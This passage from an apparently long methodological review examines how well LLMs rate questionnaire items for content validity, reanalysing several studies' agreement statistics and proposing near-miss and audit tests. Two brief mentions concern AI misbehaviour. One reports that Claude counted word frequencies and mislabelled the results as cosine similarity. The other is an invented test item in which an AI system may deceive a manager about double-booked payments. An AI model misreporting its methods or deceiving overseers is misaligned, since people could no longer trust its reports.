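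Agreement also depends heavily on the cut-off. The usual I-CVI cut-off of 0.78 requires a panel of three to be unanimous, while the two-thirds rule lets an item pass with one dissenting vote. At 0.78, the human panel would have rejected 12 of the 40 items in the first round, ten of them from the families' questionnaire. The synthetic panel would still have rejected only two of the family items. The two panels would then have agreed on between 10 and 14 of the 22 family items (45% to 64%, compared with the published 90.9%), depending on how many of the same items they rejected. In the second round, agreement on the families' questionnaire would have fallen from 20 items to 18.

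The average ratings suggest that the models were slightly more lenient than the human experts. The synthetic panel's mean was higher in six of eight comparisons (two rounds, with two parts to each questionnaire). Boone and colleagues call this pattern "synthetic optimism" but present it as something to investigate, not as an established fact. Only one difference was significant (0.58 points on the nine-point scale, p = .039), and eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time even if the panels did not differ. In the first round, however, only the synthetic panel rejected any items, so models can be more lenient than people on average and still be stricter about particular items.

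### Agreement inside each panel

Boone and colleagues report kappas from 0.20 to 1.00 for agreement within the human panel and from 0.74 to 1.00 within the synthetic panel. They identify the statistic as the fixed-marginal version of Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from the panel's approval rate. But the published values match the free-marginal version, which sets chance agreement at one half when there are two categories.

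For the three parts on which the human raters were not unanimous in the first round, the published kappas are much higher than the ordinary Fleiss' kappas would be. On one part, the ten items about building families' trust, two randomly chosen raters agreed 60% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20, the published figure. But raters who each approve 80% of items would agree 68% of the time by chance, which makes the ordinary Fleiss' kappa (0.60 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = −0.25. For the other two parts, the published values are 0.56 and 0.73, and the ordinary ones would be −0.13 and −0.07.

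The free-marginal formula is also the reason why the synthetic panel has a kappa of 1.00 wherever it approved every item.

### From combined to separate panels

The abstract of Boone and colleagues' April 2026 preprint gave kappas for panels that combined humans and models. These were 0.84 and 0.87 in the first round and 0.83 and 0.88 in the second, all above the target of 0.80. The paper published in October reports kappa separately for humans and models. It also states that the synthetic panel's kappas and content validity indices are descriptive, because the personas share an underlying model.

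The separate figures are much more informative than the combined one. Fifteen synthetic experts and three humans form 153 pairs of raters, of which 105 are all synthetic, 45 are mixed, and only 3 are all human. Fleiss' kappa averages agreement over all pairs, so a high value for the combined panel mostly shows that the models agreed with one another.

The published paper still includes a combined content validity index, in which 15 of the 18 first-round votes on the families' questionnaire came from models. For the items about families' experience of trust, the S-CVI/Ave was 0.89 among the humans, 1.00 among the models and 0.98 combined. Fifteen model approvals would have put an item above the usual cut-off even if all three humans had rejected it. As a safeguard outside the index, however, Boone and colleagues reworded or removed items based on written comments, and a human had to confirm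 any substantial change that the models suggested.

### Items that repeat each other

Relevance ratings do not detect redundancy, because two items with the same meaning can both be highly relevant. After removing the item about a doctor's honesty, which repeated another, Boone and colleagues checked the remaining items for overlap. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of items, which is close to 1 when two texts are nearly alike. The highest similarity was 0.83, below their limit of 0.90. Because the check excluded the honesty item, it could not show whether the method would have flagged that item as redundant.

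The team also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess the overlap. Its scores differed from the embedding model's by 0.42 on average when they told it to calculate cosine similarity, and by 0.14 when they let it choose the method. The transcripts showed that Claude had sometimes counted word frequencies and labelled the results "semantic embeddings" or "cosine similarity". Claude had no access to the reference embedding model, so the failure reveals little about its judgement of content. But researchers should calculate a CVR or a kappa themselves rather than rely on a model's calculation.

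### A model as the fifth expert

The study by Song and colleagues is an example of current practice. Its published figures allow a limited comparison, although the researchers did not set out to test whether ChatGPT could replace an expert.

A model can rate items higher than every human on a panel for one question and lower than most of them for another. On a three-point scale, ChatGPT's average rating for clarity was 2.91, while the four humans' averages ranged from 2.26 to 2.83. Its rating for relevance was in the middle. For necessity, which determines the CVR, its average was 2.65, lower than those of three of the four humans.

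Song and colleagues measured agreement as the share of ratings that match an item's most common rating. This share is fairly high even by chance, since four people choosing at random among three ratings would average 0.59. For relevance, the share was 0.85 among the four humans, or 3.40 matching ratings per item, and 0.87 with ChatGPT included, or 4.35 out of five. The increase of 0.95 matching ratings implies that ChatGPT gave the humans' most common rating, or one of them in a tie, on about 95% of items. The same calculation gives about 87% for clarity and 65% for necessity, so ChatGPT agreed least with the experts on necessity, the rating used to calculate the CVR.

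The effect of its vote depended on the critical value. Song and colleagues used 0.49, which they attribute to Ayre and Scally. But the exact value in Ayre and Scally's table is 1.00 for five raters, and 0.49 is close to the value in Lawshe's table for fifteen. At 0.49, an item passes if at least four of five raters call it essential, which happens by chance 19% of the time.

Under that rule, ChatGPT's vote decides whether an item passes when exactly three of the four humans call it essential. If ChatGPT also votes "essential", the CVR is 0.60 and the item passes; otherwise the CVR is 0.20 and it fails. Items with four human votes pass and items with two or fewer fail, whichever way ChatGPT votes.

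Song and colleagues also compared the mean CVR of 0.58 with the threshold of 0.49, but that threshold is a critical value for single items. A mean of 0.58 corresponds to about four "essential" votes out of five per item, one fewer than the exact test requires. The necessity ratings therefore support the items less strongly than the published comparison suggests, whether or not the model's vote is counted.

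### Comparisons that use an answer key

Some researchers have compared both human and model judgments with an answer key, which can show which is closer to the accepted answer when they disagree. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco, 2025) used two established questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits. Ten psychology graduate students in Naples rated how essential each item was to each trait, using Lawshe's three categories. Milano and colleagues then assigned each item to the trait with the most favourable ratings and checked the result against the questionnaire's own key.

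For each of the five embedding models in this study, a program assigned every item to the trait whose other items it resembled most, so the models did not vote as a panel would. On a questionnaire that describes behaviour, the students placed 84% of the items correctly and the models between 64% and 80%. On a questionnaire of short descriptions, such as being talkative, the students placed 72.5% correctly and the best model 97.5%. That model had been trained on people's answers to other personality questionnaires, including some on the same five traits.

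Milano and colleagues report that a multilingual model also beat the students on the short descriptions, by 77.5% to 72%. It is the closest comparison because it was the only model that read the items in Italian, as the students did. But the model's scores for the five traits, which range from 50% to 100%, average 72.5%, the same as the students' and lower than the reported 77.5%.

The method is weak as a test of content validity because it compares an item with the other items that the developers assigned to the trait, not with a definition of the trait. If ten items for a deception test all measured flattery, they would resemble one another, so the program would assign them all to deception and be scored as correct. The students could say that an item did not fit its trait, and for half of the extraversion items in the behavioural questionnaire, their ratings favoured another trait. Either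 they misjudged these items or the items are ambiguous, and in both cases the students' votes alone would be a doubtful standard for a model.

*The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices* (2026) examines a reading test similar to the one Gurdil and colleagues studied. A Q-matrix is a table that shows which skills each test item requires, such as vocabulary or making inferences. In May 2025, the researchers had five AI tools and several human experts fill in a Q-matrix for the test, then compared the results with a validated version. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.63 with the validated table and did better than every human expert, particularly on comprehension skills. The other four models had kappas from 0.12 to 0.33, and the humans generally did slightly better than most of the models.

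ChatGPT 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 agreed almost perfectly with each other (kappa = 0.97) but much less with the validated table (kappa = 0.24 and 0.26, respectively). A developer who had only these ratings could easily have mistaken the agreement between two companies' models for accuracy. Newer models may score higher, but developers would still need to check agreement between two models against something else.

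In *Assessing multiple choice question quality in internal medicine*, three models and human experts reviewed the same medical exam questions, all from a single institution. Two of the models, Claude and Gemini, had moderate to strong agreement with the experts on the cognitive level of the questions. Agreement was weak on whether a question matched its intended learning outcome, which is the judgement closest to content validity.

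### Related uses of models

Models can also learn to predict experts' ratings. *Transformer-Based Support for Content-Validity Pre-Screening in Educational Materials* used four experts' ratings of 652 Indonesian educational items to train models to predict each item's Aiken's V and whether it was essential. That is many times more items than the direct comparisons used. However, a model trained this way learns the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence about the items.

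Pillet, Larsen and colleagues (2025) developed RATER, a system that learned from a much wider base of scales, drawn from 2,443 journal articles across eight disciplines. It assesses whether items correspond to their construct, whether they are distinct from other constructs, and whether together they cover the construct. The CVR and the I-CVI do not assess this coverage. They report six studies in support of RATER's accuracy, reliability and usefulness, and recommend it as an aid to scale development.

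In an early comparison from 2024, Ruiz Mendoza, Pedroza Zúñiga and López García had ChatGPT and four people write 84 items for a university entrance exam, then asked two human judges and ChatGPT to rate them. This design risked bias because ChatGPT rated its own items alongside those written by people.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists Boone and colleagues' two rounds separately because the panels and the question changed between them. The verdicts are based on their two-thirds rule. For Milano and colleagues, the percentages are averages of the published figures for the five traits.

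| Study and items | Human raters | AI raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurdil and colleagues: 25 English reading items | 4 | 4 | No significant difference in CVR or I-CVI |
| Boone and colleagues, round 1: 22 family items | 3 | 15 (5 personas, each played by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4) | Same verdict on 20; only the models rejected the other 2 |
| Boone and colleagues, round 1: 18 physician items | 3 | 9 (3 personas, same three models) | Same verdict on 16; only the models rejected the other 2 |
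| Boone and colleagues, round 2: 22 family items | 7 | 5 (personas of Claude Sonnet 4) | Same verdict on 20; only the humans rejected the other 2 |
| Boone and colleagues, round 2: 18 physician items | 5 | 3 (personas of Claude Sonnet 4) | Both panels approved all 18 |
| Song and colleagues: 43 items on AI literacy | 4 | 1 (ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking) | ChatGPT gave the humans' most common rating on about 95% of items for relevance and 65% for necessity |
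| Milano and colleagues: 50 behavioural personality items | 10 students | 5 embedding models, no votes | Correct trait: students 84%, models 64–80% |
| Milano and colleagues: short personality descriptions | 10 students | 5 embedding models, no votes | Correct trait: students 72.5%, models 72.5–97.5% |
| *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*: reading items | Several experts | 5 models | Models' kappa with the validated table: 0.12–0.63 |
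| *Assessing multiple choice question quality in internal medicine*: exam questions | Expert consensus | 3 models | Weak agreement on fit with learning outcomes |
| *Are LLMs better expert judges?*: items rated for relevance, plus control items | Students and academics | 11 models, each queried repeatedly | Discussed in the next section |

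## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

When a model and an expert panel disagree about an item, their votes alone cannot show which of them is right. Researchers can solve this by establishing the correct answers before anyone rates the items. Some add control items chosen because they do not belong in the pool. Others take a published questionnaire and ask raters which trait each item measures. Both methods score raters on accuracy instead of agreement, so a model can score higher than the experts.

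Suppose a pool contains 30 relevant items and 10 control items that should be rejected. The experts keep all 30 relevant items and reject eight of the controls, while a model keeps the same 30 and rejects all ten controls. The model and the experts agree on 38 of 40 items (kappa = 0.86), and an agreement study would count the two controls that only the model rejected against the model. Scored against the known answers, the model is right on all 40 items and the experts are right on 38.

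A report of such a test should give both the share of control items that the judge rejects and the share of relevant items that it keeps, because a judge could reject every control item by rejecting everything.

### Eleven models and distant control items

The best evidence that models can rate items better than people comes from *Are LLMs better expert judges?*, in which psychology students, academic experts and eleven models rated how relevant items were to a construct. Four of the models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) identified the irrelevant control items with high accuracy and outperformed the human panels. Their repeated runs also agreed almost perfectly, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha and Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which reflects how similarly raters rank the items.

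The accuracy is much more informative than the agreement, because runs of one model share most of their errors. The result also held when the researchers treated individual model instances as separate judges, which together identified all the control items. But repeated runs do not add control items, so having a model rate five items fifty times each still tests it on only five items.

The main limitation, as the preprint notes, is that the control items were conceptually far from the construct. Rejecting an item about mental arithmetic from an extraversion questionnaire takes attention but hardly any knowledge of psychology. Survey researchers use equally obvious items to catch respondents who are not reading. Some of the human raters' errors may therefore reflect boredom, which weakens a panel but does not show that the models understood the construct better. The preprint recommends using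 LLM ratings alongside human expertise for now.

Item writers seldom produce items that are plainly irrelevant to the construct. If a pool has 20 bad items, perhaps two are plainly irrelevant and 18 measure something close to the construct. A judge that rejects every plainly irrelevant item but only half of the close ones would catch 11 of the 20, yet it would get a perfect score on a test whose control items are all plainly irrelevant.

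### Closer control items with human raters

Kreitchmann, Nájera and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Content Validity Assessment With Item Response Theory Modeling*, used control items that were closer to the construct, though they tested only human judges. Eight psychologists with doctorates and thirteen people without a psychology degree rated how relevant 120 personality items were to conscientiousness, on a four-point scale. The developers of the item bank had written 96 of the items to measure conscientiousness. The other 24 covered the remaining Big Five traits, with six items for each.

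The experts' I-CVIs correlated with the key at 0.62. The correlation would have been 1 if every expert had approved all the conscientiousness items and rejected all the others. The experts therefore fell some way short of reproducing the key, even with a written definition, which leaves room for a model to do better.

Kreitchmann and colleagues also estimated how well each person told relevant items from irrelevant ones. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that usually describes how people answer test questions, and put the raters in the place of the questions:

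P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here θ is the item's relevance, in standard deviations from the average of the pool. The threshold b_k is the relevance at which the rater has an even chance of giving a rating of at least k, so a strict rater has high thresholds. The slope a measures how sharply the rater distinguishes between items. One expert, with a slope of 3.11, had a 6% probability of giving a 3 or a 4 to an item one standard deviation below average and a 97% probability of doing so for an item one standard deviation above average. For a non-expert with a slope of 0.94, the probabilities were 33% and 77%. The average slope was 2.91 among the experts and 1.73 among the non-experts.

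Relevance scores that took these differences into account correlated with the key at 0.67, a modest improvement on the I-CVI. A researcher could include an LLM in the same analysis as one more rater and compare its slope with the experts'. Including ten runs of the LLM would be a mistake, because the method assumes that raters judge independently and estimates slopes without using the key. The ten runs would largely determine θ, so they would appear to be the most discriminating raters on the panel.

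### Matching items to personality traits

Milano and colleagues compared graduate students with embedding models, using the answer keys of two Big Five questionnaires. The table gives the results by trait for the students and for the best model on each questionnaire. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which imply eight items per trait for the short descriptions, although the full inventory has 44 items.

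| Trait | Behavioural items: students | Behavioural items: best model | Short descriptions: students | Short descriptions: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Conscientiousness | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Extraversion | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Neuroticism | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Openness | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
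| Total | 42 of 50 (84%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |

Milano and colleagues report the students' accuracy on the behavioural items as 82% in their text but 84% in their table, and 84% fits the figures for the five traits. They conclude that people are better at interpreting behaviour, which they say takes context and experience, and that models are better with short verbal descriptions. The data support only the second conclusion. On the behavioural items, the students beat the best model by two items out of 50, and the p-value from a standard test for paired verdicts cannot be below 0.5 for a gap that small. On the short descriptions, the best model's lead of ten items is too large to attribute to chance (p < .01).

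The method may also penalize a model for recognizing opposites. Questionnaires often measure a trait in both directions, so an extraversion scale may include both "talkative" and "quiet". The program assigns an item to a trait only by how closely it resembles the trait's other items. SurveyBot, one of the five models, was trained to give opposites a negative similarity, which helps when predicting how people's answers will correlate. In this test, however, "quiet" would score as unlike the other extraversion items, and the program might assign it to another trait. The best model on the short descriptions was trained on correlations without their signs, so it could treat "quiet" and "talkative" as closely related.

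This may be why SurveyBot did worse than its untrained base model on the behavioural items (64% against 70%). Milano and colleagues report that it also did worse on the short descriptions (75% against 80%), but its scores for the five traits average 80%, so the two models were level.

Prompted models already score near the maximum on such tasks. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models the items of four well-known questionnaires and asked which dimension each item measured. On one of these, the English version of the inventory from which the short descriptions came, the models' average F1 was 0.96. F1 combines the share of a trait's items that a model correctly assigns to it with the share of the model's assignments to that trait that are correct. Guessing among five traits would give about 0.2. GPT-5 and Claude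 Sonnet 4.5 classified every item correctly.

### Who decides the right answer

In all of these tests, a researcher or the questionnaire's developer decided which answer was right. Milano and colleagues acknowledge that their answer keys could be wrong or fit one culture better than another. Published scales can also contain items that do not belong. Colquitt and colleagues cite a 1994 critique by Stone-Romero, who described scales of strain and job attitudes whose items missed relevant content or covered irrelevant content.

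An error in the answer key lowers the scores of raters who judge the item correctly. Suppose the developer has assigned five of 100 items to the wrong trait. An expert who judges every item correctly scores 95%, while a model that has learned the developer's assignments scores 100%. A lead of a few points over the experts may therefore show only that the model is better at predicting how developers assign items.

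Pillet and colleagues built RATER from published scales. It uses two models, RATERC and RATERD, and draws on BERT, an architecture designed for analysing text, and GPT, which generates it. Published scales provide many examples, but each one shows only where its developers placed the items, and they may have been wrong. Researchers also borrow and reword one another's items, so a random split will put near-copies in both the training set and the test set. A better test of such a system would hold back all the scales for certain constructs from training.

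Test takers' answers can provide a key that is independent of the developer's intentions. Kreitchmann and colleagues used the answers of 871 university students to estimate each item's factor loading on conscientiousness, which measures how closely answers to the item follow the general trait. Across the 96 conscientiousness items, the size of the loadings correlated at 0.58 with the experts' I-CVIs and at 0.67 with the scores from item response theory. The experts' judgements of wording therefore predicted a good deal about how the items would work.

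The loadings also differ among items that the developer's key counts as equally correct. Their average size was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.17. An item one standard deviation below average has a loading of 0.19 and shares less than 4% of its variance with general conscientiousness. A low loading is not always a fault, because an item may be a good measure of one part of the trait, such as orderliness. Loadings also depend on who answered the questionnaire. They are most useful as a second key, and an item on which the two keys differ is worth checking before anyone marks a rater wrong on it.

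### Items that the models have already seen

A model may also know the answers because the questionnaire was in its training data. To measure this, Han and colleagues hid the most informative word of each item and asked the models to supply it. On the Big Five inventory, GPT-5 recovered 84% of the hidden words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 67%, while the average for all 21 models was 34%. Models can guess some words from the rest of the sentence, so these figures somewhat overstate how much they had memorized.

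In a stricter task, Han and colleagues gave the models only the questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked them to write out the item. They then measured how similar in meaning each answer was to the real item. The average similarity over the four questionnaires was 0.31, about the same as the 0.32 for a general description of the trait, so most models did not reproduce the items. GPT-5 was an exception, with a similarity of 0.67 on the Big Five inventory, compared with 0.32 for the general description.

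Han and colleagues interpret the models' success at matching items to dimensions as a further sign of contamination. But their own figures suggest that a model can match items well without remembering the wording. GPT-4o mini recovered only 17% of the hidden words in the Big Five inventory but had an F1 of 0.96, and GLM-4 32B recovered 12% and had an F1 of 0.93. A model might match "talkative" to "extraversion" because it knows what both words mean, or because it learned from textbooks and articles which descriptions belong to which trait. High accuracy on a famous questionnaire fits either explanation, so it is weak evidence that a model can judge new items, which are the ones that developers need help with.

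Rewording the published items can separate the two explanations. A researcher could rewrite each item so that it keeps its meaning but shares few words with the original, then give both versions to the models and to people who have never seen the questionnaire. For example, a model might place 98% of the originals and 86% of the rewritten items correctly, while the people place 80% of both. The people's equal scores would suggest that the rewritten items are no harder, so the model's extra 12 points on the originals would probably come from memory. The model would still lead the people by six points on the rewritten items, compared with 18 on the originals.

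### Near-miss items

A harder test would use near-miss items, which resemble good items but measure a neighbouring construct. Colquitt and colleagues similarly argue that, in the sorting method, comparing an item with neighbouring constructs sets a higher bar than comparing its results with random sorting. When Anderson and Gerbing first demonstrated the method in 1991, they had two groups of 20 students sort 35 items among five consumer traits, including thrill-seeking and impulse purchasing. The results predicted the items' factor loadings in a later analysis, so sorting among neighbouring constructs can give some indication of how items will work.

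The thrill-seeking item in the table comes from that study, and the other items are invented.

| Construct | Relevant item | Distant control item | Near-miss item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrill-seeking | "I take dares just for fun" | "I keep my receipts" | "I buy things on the spur of the moment" (impulse purchasing) |
| Extraversion | "I start conversations with strangers" | "I can add up a bill in my head" | "I worry about what strangers think of me" (neuroticism) |
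| An AI system's tendency to deceive | The system's records show that it booked a payment twice, and a manager asks whether the books are in order | A user asks the system to convert a recipe to grams | The manager asks the same question, but the system's records stop before the second booking (bookkeeping) |

The two bookkeeping scenarios differ only in whether the system can know about the double payment. If the definition of deception requires that knowledge, the answer key follows from the definition, not from the developer's opinion of each item. Personality items are harder to write this way, because changing the wording can alter several things at once. For workplace scales, Colquitt and colleagues list two neighbouring constructs for each of the 112 they studied. For example, the neighbours of a scale measuring how tired employees are of doing more than their job requires are role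 overload and stress. Researchers could write near-miss items from those definitions, using new wording to avoid contamination.

The judges should see the two items of a pair separately, mixed with many others, because the altered detail would stand out if the items were side by side. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it keeps the relevant item and rejects the near miss. A judge that approves everything therefore scores zero, and one that approves items at random scores at most 25% on average. The test also needs a fair number of pairs. Even with 50 pairs, a judge that scores 90% has a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%.

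The answer key also needs to be checked, preferably by specialists who are not on the expert panel. Before the test, they would see the definition and both items side by side, with the altered detail marked, which would make their task much easier than the judges'. The researchers could then discard the pairs on which these specialists disagree and keep those that only the panel finds difficult. If they instead discarded every pair that the panel got wrong, no model could beat the panel.

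## Audits of item defects by LLMs, experts and novices

A relevance vote records whether a rater approves of an item but not why. In an audit, raters answer yes or no to each fault on a checklist, which shows researchers what kinds of fault a judge misses. For example, the invented survey question "Do you exercise regularly and eat a healthy diet?" asks about two things at once, uses the vague word "regularly", and has one answer that clearly sounds better. Two judges may both reject this question even though one noticed all three faults and the other only the first.

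Most checklists deal with how an item is worded. An item can be badly worded and still relevant to its construct, so audits are only indirect evidence of how well LLMs rate content validity. Their advantage is that the audited items have many faults, whereas the panels in the direct comparisons rejected almost no items.

### 118 draft survey questions

*Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) used the Question Appraisal System, a 1999 checklist of 27 yes-or-no decisions about features such as clarity, memory, sensitivity and response categories. Students on a master's course wrote 118 draft questions and audited their own. One of the researchers, who has more than twenty years' experience in questionnaire design, audited all of them again. GPT-4, a 2023 model that was already old by the time of the test in September 2025, also audited them all, using a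 prompt that contained the checklist but no examples of faults.

GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question, the students 6.3 and the expert 12.1. Agreement (AC1) was 0.62 between GPT-4 and the students, 0.36 between GPT-4 and the expert, and 0.38 between the expert and the students. Roberts and colleagues conclude that LLMs detect problems more like novices than like experts.

GPT-4 resembled the students mainly in how few problems it flagged. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the students on about 76% of the decisions, slightly more than GPT-4 did (74%). It would have agreed with the expert on 55%, compared with GPT-4's 63%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published rates over all the decisions together, is 0.13 between GPT-4 and the students and 0.19 between GPT-4 and the expert. By that measure, GPT-4 was no closer to the students than to the expert.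 The students' kappas may be low partly because 76 of them did the auditing, each with their own standards.

The students do not seem to have gone easy on their own questions. On 30 of the questions, they flagged 6.5 problems per question, while a research assistant who had not written them and had no training in questionnaire design flagged 6.4.

### Equal agreement with half as many problems

Two more experts audited the same 30 questions, as did a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in May 2026. That model is much newer than GPT-4, though stronger models have since appeared. The paper's description of its method names GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a note under one of its tables names GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table in this section averages the published figures for each kind of pair, and its kappas are again calculated from the published rates.

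| Pair | Percent agreement | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 72% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 and an expert | 69% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Claude and an expert | 69% | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| A novice and an expert | 65% | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| A model and a novice | 71% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 and Claude | 83% | 0.73 | 0.43 |

Judged by AC1, either model could be mistaken for another expert, yet the models flagged an average of 5.2 problems per question and the experts 9.7. The paper's table gives the experts an AC1 of 0.51, but its text gives a higher value. That value would put the models slightly behind the experts, but the gap in AC1 would still be too small to show how many fewer problems the models flagged.

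An invented case shows how this can happen. Expert A flags 10 of the 27 possible problems in a question. Expert B also flags 10, including six of A's, so the two disagree on eight decisions and agree on 19. A model flags only four problems, including three of A's, so it also disagrees with A on eight decisions and agrees on 19. Percent agreement with A is 70% in both cases, although B found twice as many of A's problems as the model did. AC1 is higher for the model (0.52 against 0.44), while kappa is higher for expert B (0.36 against 0.28).

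Roberts and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa becomes unstable when raters rarely flag a problem. That is a good reason to use AC1 for a single decision, such as whether a question has conflicting instructions. It matters less when all the decisions are pooled, because the experts flagged 37% of them.

The experts' strictness also affected how well the models agreed with them. Both models agreed best with the most lenient expert, who flagged 7.3 problems per question (AC1 = 0.55 for each model). With the strictest, who flagged 11.3, GPT-4 reached 0.35 and Claude 0.40. A study with only the most lenient expert would have reported much better agreement.

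The two models agreed with each other more than any other pair did, partly because both flagged few defects. Two raters who flag that rarely would agree on 69% of decisions by chance, and the models' kappa is about the same as the experts'. The AC1 of 0.73 therefore does not prove that the models share blind spots.

### Which problems the models missed

The next table gives the share of possible problems that each group flagged on the 30 questions.

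| Part of the checklist | GPT-4 | Claude | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 25% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| Instructions | 9% | 20% | 11% | 23% |
| Clarity | 33% | 36% | 47% | 58% |
| Assumptions | 13% | 20% | 23% | 42% |
| Knowledge and memory | 9% | 18% | 22% | 29% |
| Sensitivity | 10% | 31% | 26% | 39% |
| Response categories | 9% | 21% | 17% | 37% |
| Other | 0% | 0% | 24% | 20% |

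GPT-4 came closest to the experts on reading problems and was furthest behind them on sensitivity and response categories. To spot a missing response category, a judge has to think of a respondent whom none of the answers fits, and spotting a sensitive question requires anticipating what people would rather not admit. On the full set of 118 questions, GPT-4 was also much less likely than the students to catch questions that ask two things at once. Such questions directly affect validity because nobody can tell which part a respondent answered.

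Claude did much better than GPT-4 on some of these. Roberts and colleagues grouped five kinds of problem that can bias answers: demands on memory, difficult calculations, sensitive topics, sensitive wording, and a hint that one answer is more acceptable. Of the problems in this group that the first expert flagged in the 30 questions, GPT-4 also flagged 21%, the novices 42%, Claude 62% and the other experts 67%. Claude, the newer model, nearly matched the other experts in an area where GPT-4's weakness had looked typical of LLMs. But Claude still flagged only about half as many problems with assumptions and response categories as the experts did.

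On the full set, the expert confirmed about 75% of GPT-4's flags and 69% of the students'. Flags placed at random would have matched the expert's about 45% of the time. But GPT-4 found only 22% of the problems the expert identified, while the students found 37%. GPT-4 needed less than a minute per question, compared with about 15 minutes for an expert. A developer could reasonably use such a model to collect objections, but should not assume that a question is sound because the model didn't flag it.

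### Whether the experts flagged too much

These comparisons count the experts' flags as real problems. Roberts and colleagues warn against that, citing earlier research suggesting that this checklist encourages a low threshold for flagging problems and produces many false positives. The first expert flagged at least one clarity problem in 98% of the questions and at least one response-category problem in 94%. The questions were student drafts and may well have been that bad. But if half of those flags were spurious, GPT-4's low detection rate would partly reflect better judgement.

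A quick check is possible with the 30 questions that have three expert audits. Researchers could keep only the problems that at least two experts flagged and count how many of those each model found. If most of the problems the models missed were flagged by only one expert, that would support the claim of over-flagging but not prove it, since a lone expert is sometimes right.

Detection is easier to measure when the faults are planted. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026), by three members of the same team, used 20 questions with deliberate faults and seven questions from the European Social Survey as controls. The best arrangement had a proprietary model simulate a cognitive interview, in which a respondent explains how they understand a question, and it detected 75% of the known problems with few false positives. Models with openly available weights detected more of the problems but were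 much worse at telling flawed questions from good ones. The results also depended heavily on the prompt, and prompts that suited the open models did poorly on the proprietary one.

Seven controls are too few to measure over-flagging precisely. Giving a larger set of this kind to experts as well as models could settle the dispute over whether experts notice more faults or just have a low threshold for flagging items. Either would lead them to flag more of the planted faults, but a low threshold would also lead them to flag more of the controls.

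Researchers can also check whether flagged items cause trouble for the people who answer them. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews 14 studies of automated flaw detection. One of them compared automated flags on 7,126 science and mathematics questions with students' answers. The flags accounted for about 22% of the variation in difficulty overall but only 3% in mathematics. In another study, questions flagged for confusing features took test takers 14% to 29% longer on average. These are only associations, since a hard topic may both slow people down and lead to awkward wording. Giving one group the original version of each question and a comparable group the repaired version would show whether the flagged fault was responsible.

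### A model that flagged more than the expert

LLMs are not always lenient. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (Metheney and Yehle, 2025) describes an earlier audit of 262 questions from three established surveys, including the World Values Survey. In late 2023, Metheney and Yehle asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for up to five features of each question that could lead respondents to interpret it differently. They sorted the models' comments into eleven kinds of problem, and Metheney audited the questions herself using the same list.

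The models and the human agreed on about 80% of the decisions. The models alone flagged a problem in about 15% of cases and the human alone in about 5%, the reverse of the pattern in Roberts and colleagues' study. These figures imply that the models found roughly two thirds of the problems the human flagged, whereas GPT-4 later found 22% of those the expert flagged.

The prompt is the most likely reason for the difference. A model asked to name up to five features will try to find five, whereas one answering 27 yes-or-no questions can answer no to all of them. Off-task comments about why people might answer differently tended to come fourth or fifth, which suggests that the models had run out of real objections. Nearly every set of comments also cited a vague term, which raised the number of both matches and false alarms. The questions differed too, and professional surveys have fewer faults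 to find than student drafts.

Percent agreement is not very informative here either. According to the published figures, the human flagged only about 15% of the possible problems, so a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with her on about 85% of the decisions, more than the models did.

Some of the extra flags came from missing context. For instance, the models flagged a question for assuming that the respondent had no passport, because their input did not include the earlier question that filtered out passport holders. A model given the whole questionnaire could have avoided this mistake. Leniency therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and researchers who report how many faults an LLM found need to publish the prompt and describe any other material the model was given.

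### Flaws in exam questions

*Assessing multiple choice question quality in internal medicine* had three experts in medical education and three models check 85 exam questions for 13 technical flaws. By majority vote, the experts found at least one flaw in 50 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 55 questions, including 86% of those the experts considered flawed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 56, including 88%. Llama 3.3 found no flaws in almost all of the questions and caught 10% of those the experts considered flawed.

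However, a judge can flag the right question for the wrong reason. The models agreed with the experts most on negatively worded questions, such as those that ask which option is not a symptom. The experts marked 28 of these, and Claude and Gemini each marked 32, with a kappa of 0.90 between each model and the experts. The experts and Gemini each marked 14 questions for having a correct answer that stands out from the other options, but the kappa of 0.06 implies that only three were the same. Claude marked four questions for having options that differ in structure, and the experts marked eight different ones. A judge can identify negative wording from a word such as "not", but has to imagine guessing the answer to notice that it stands out.

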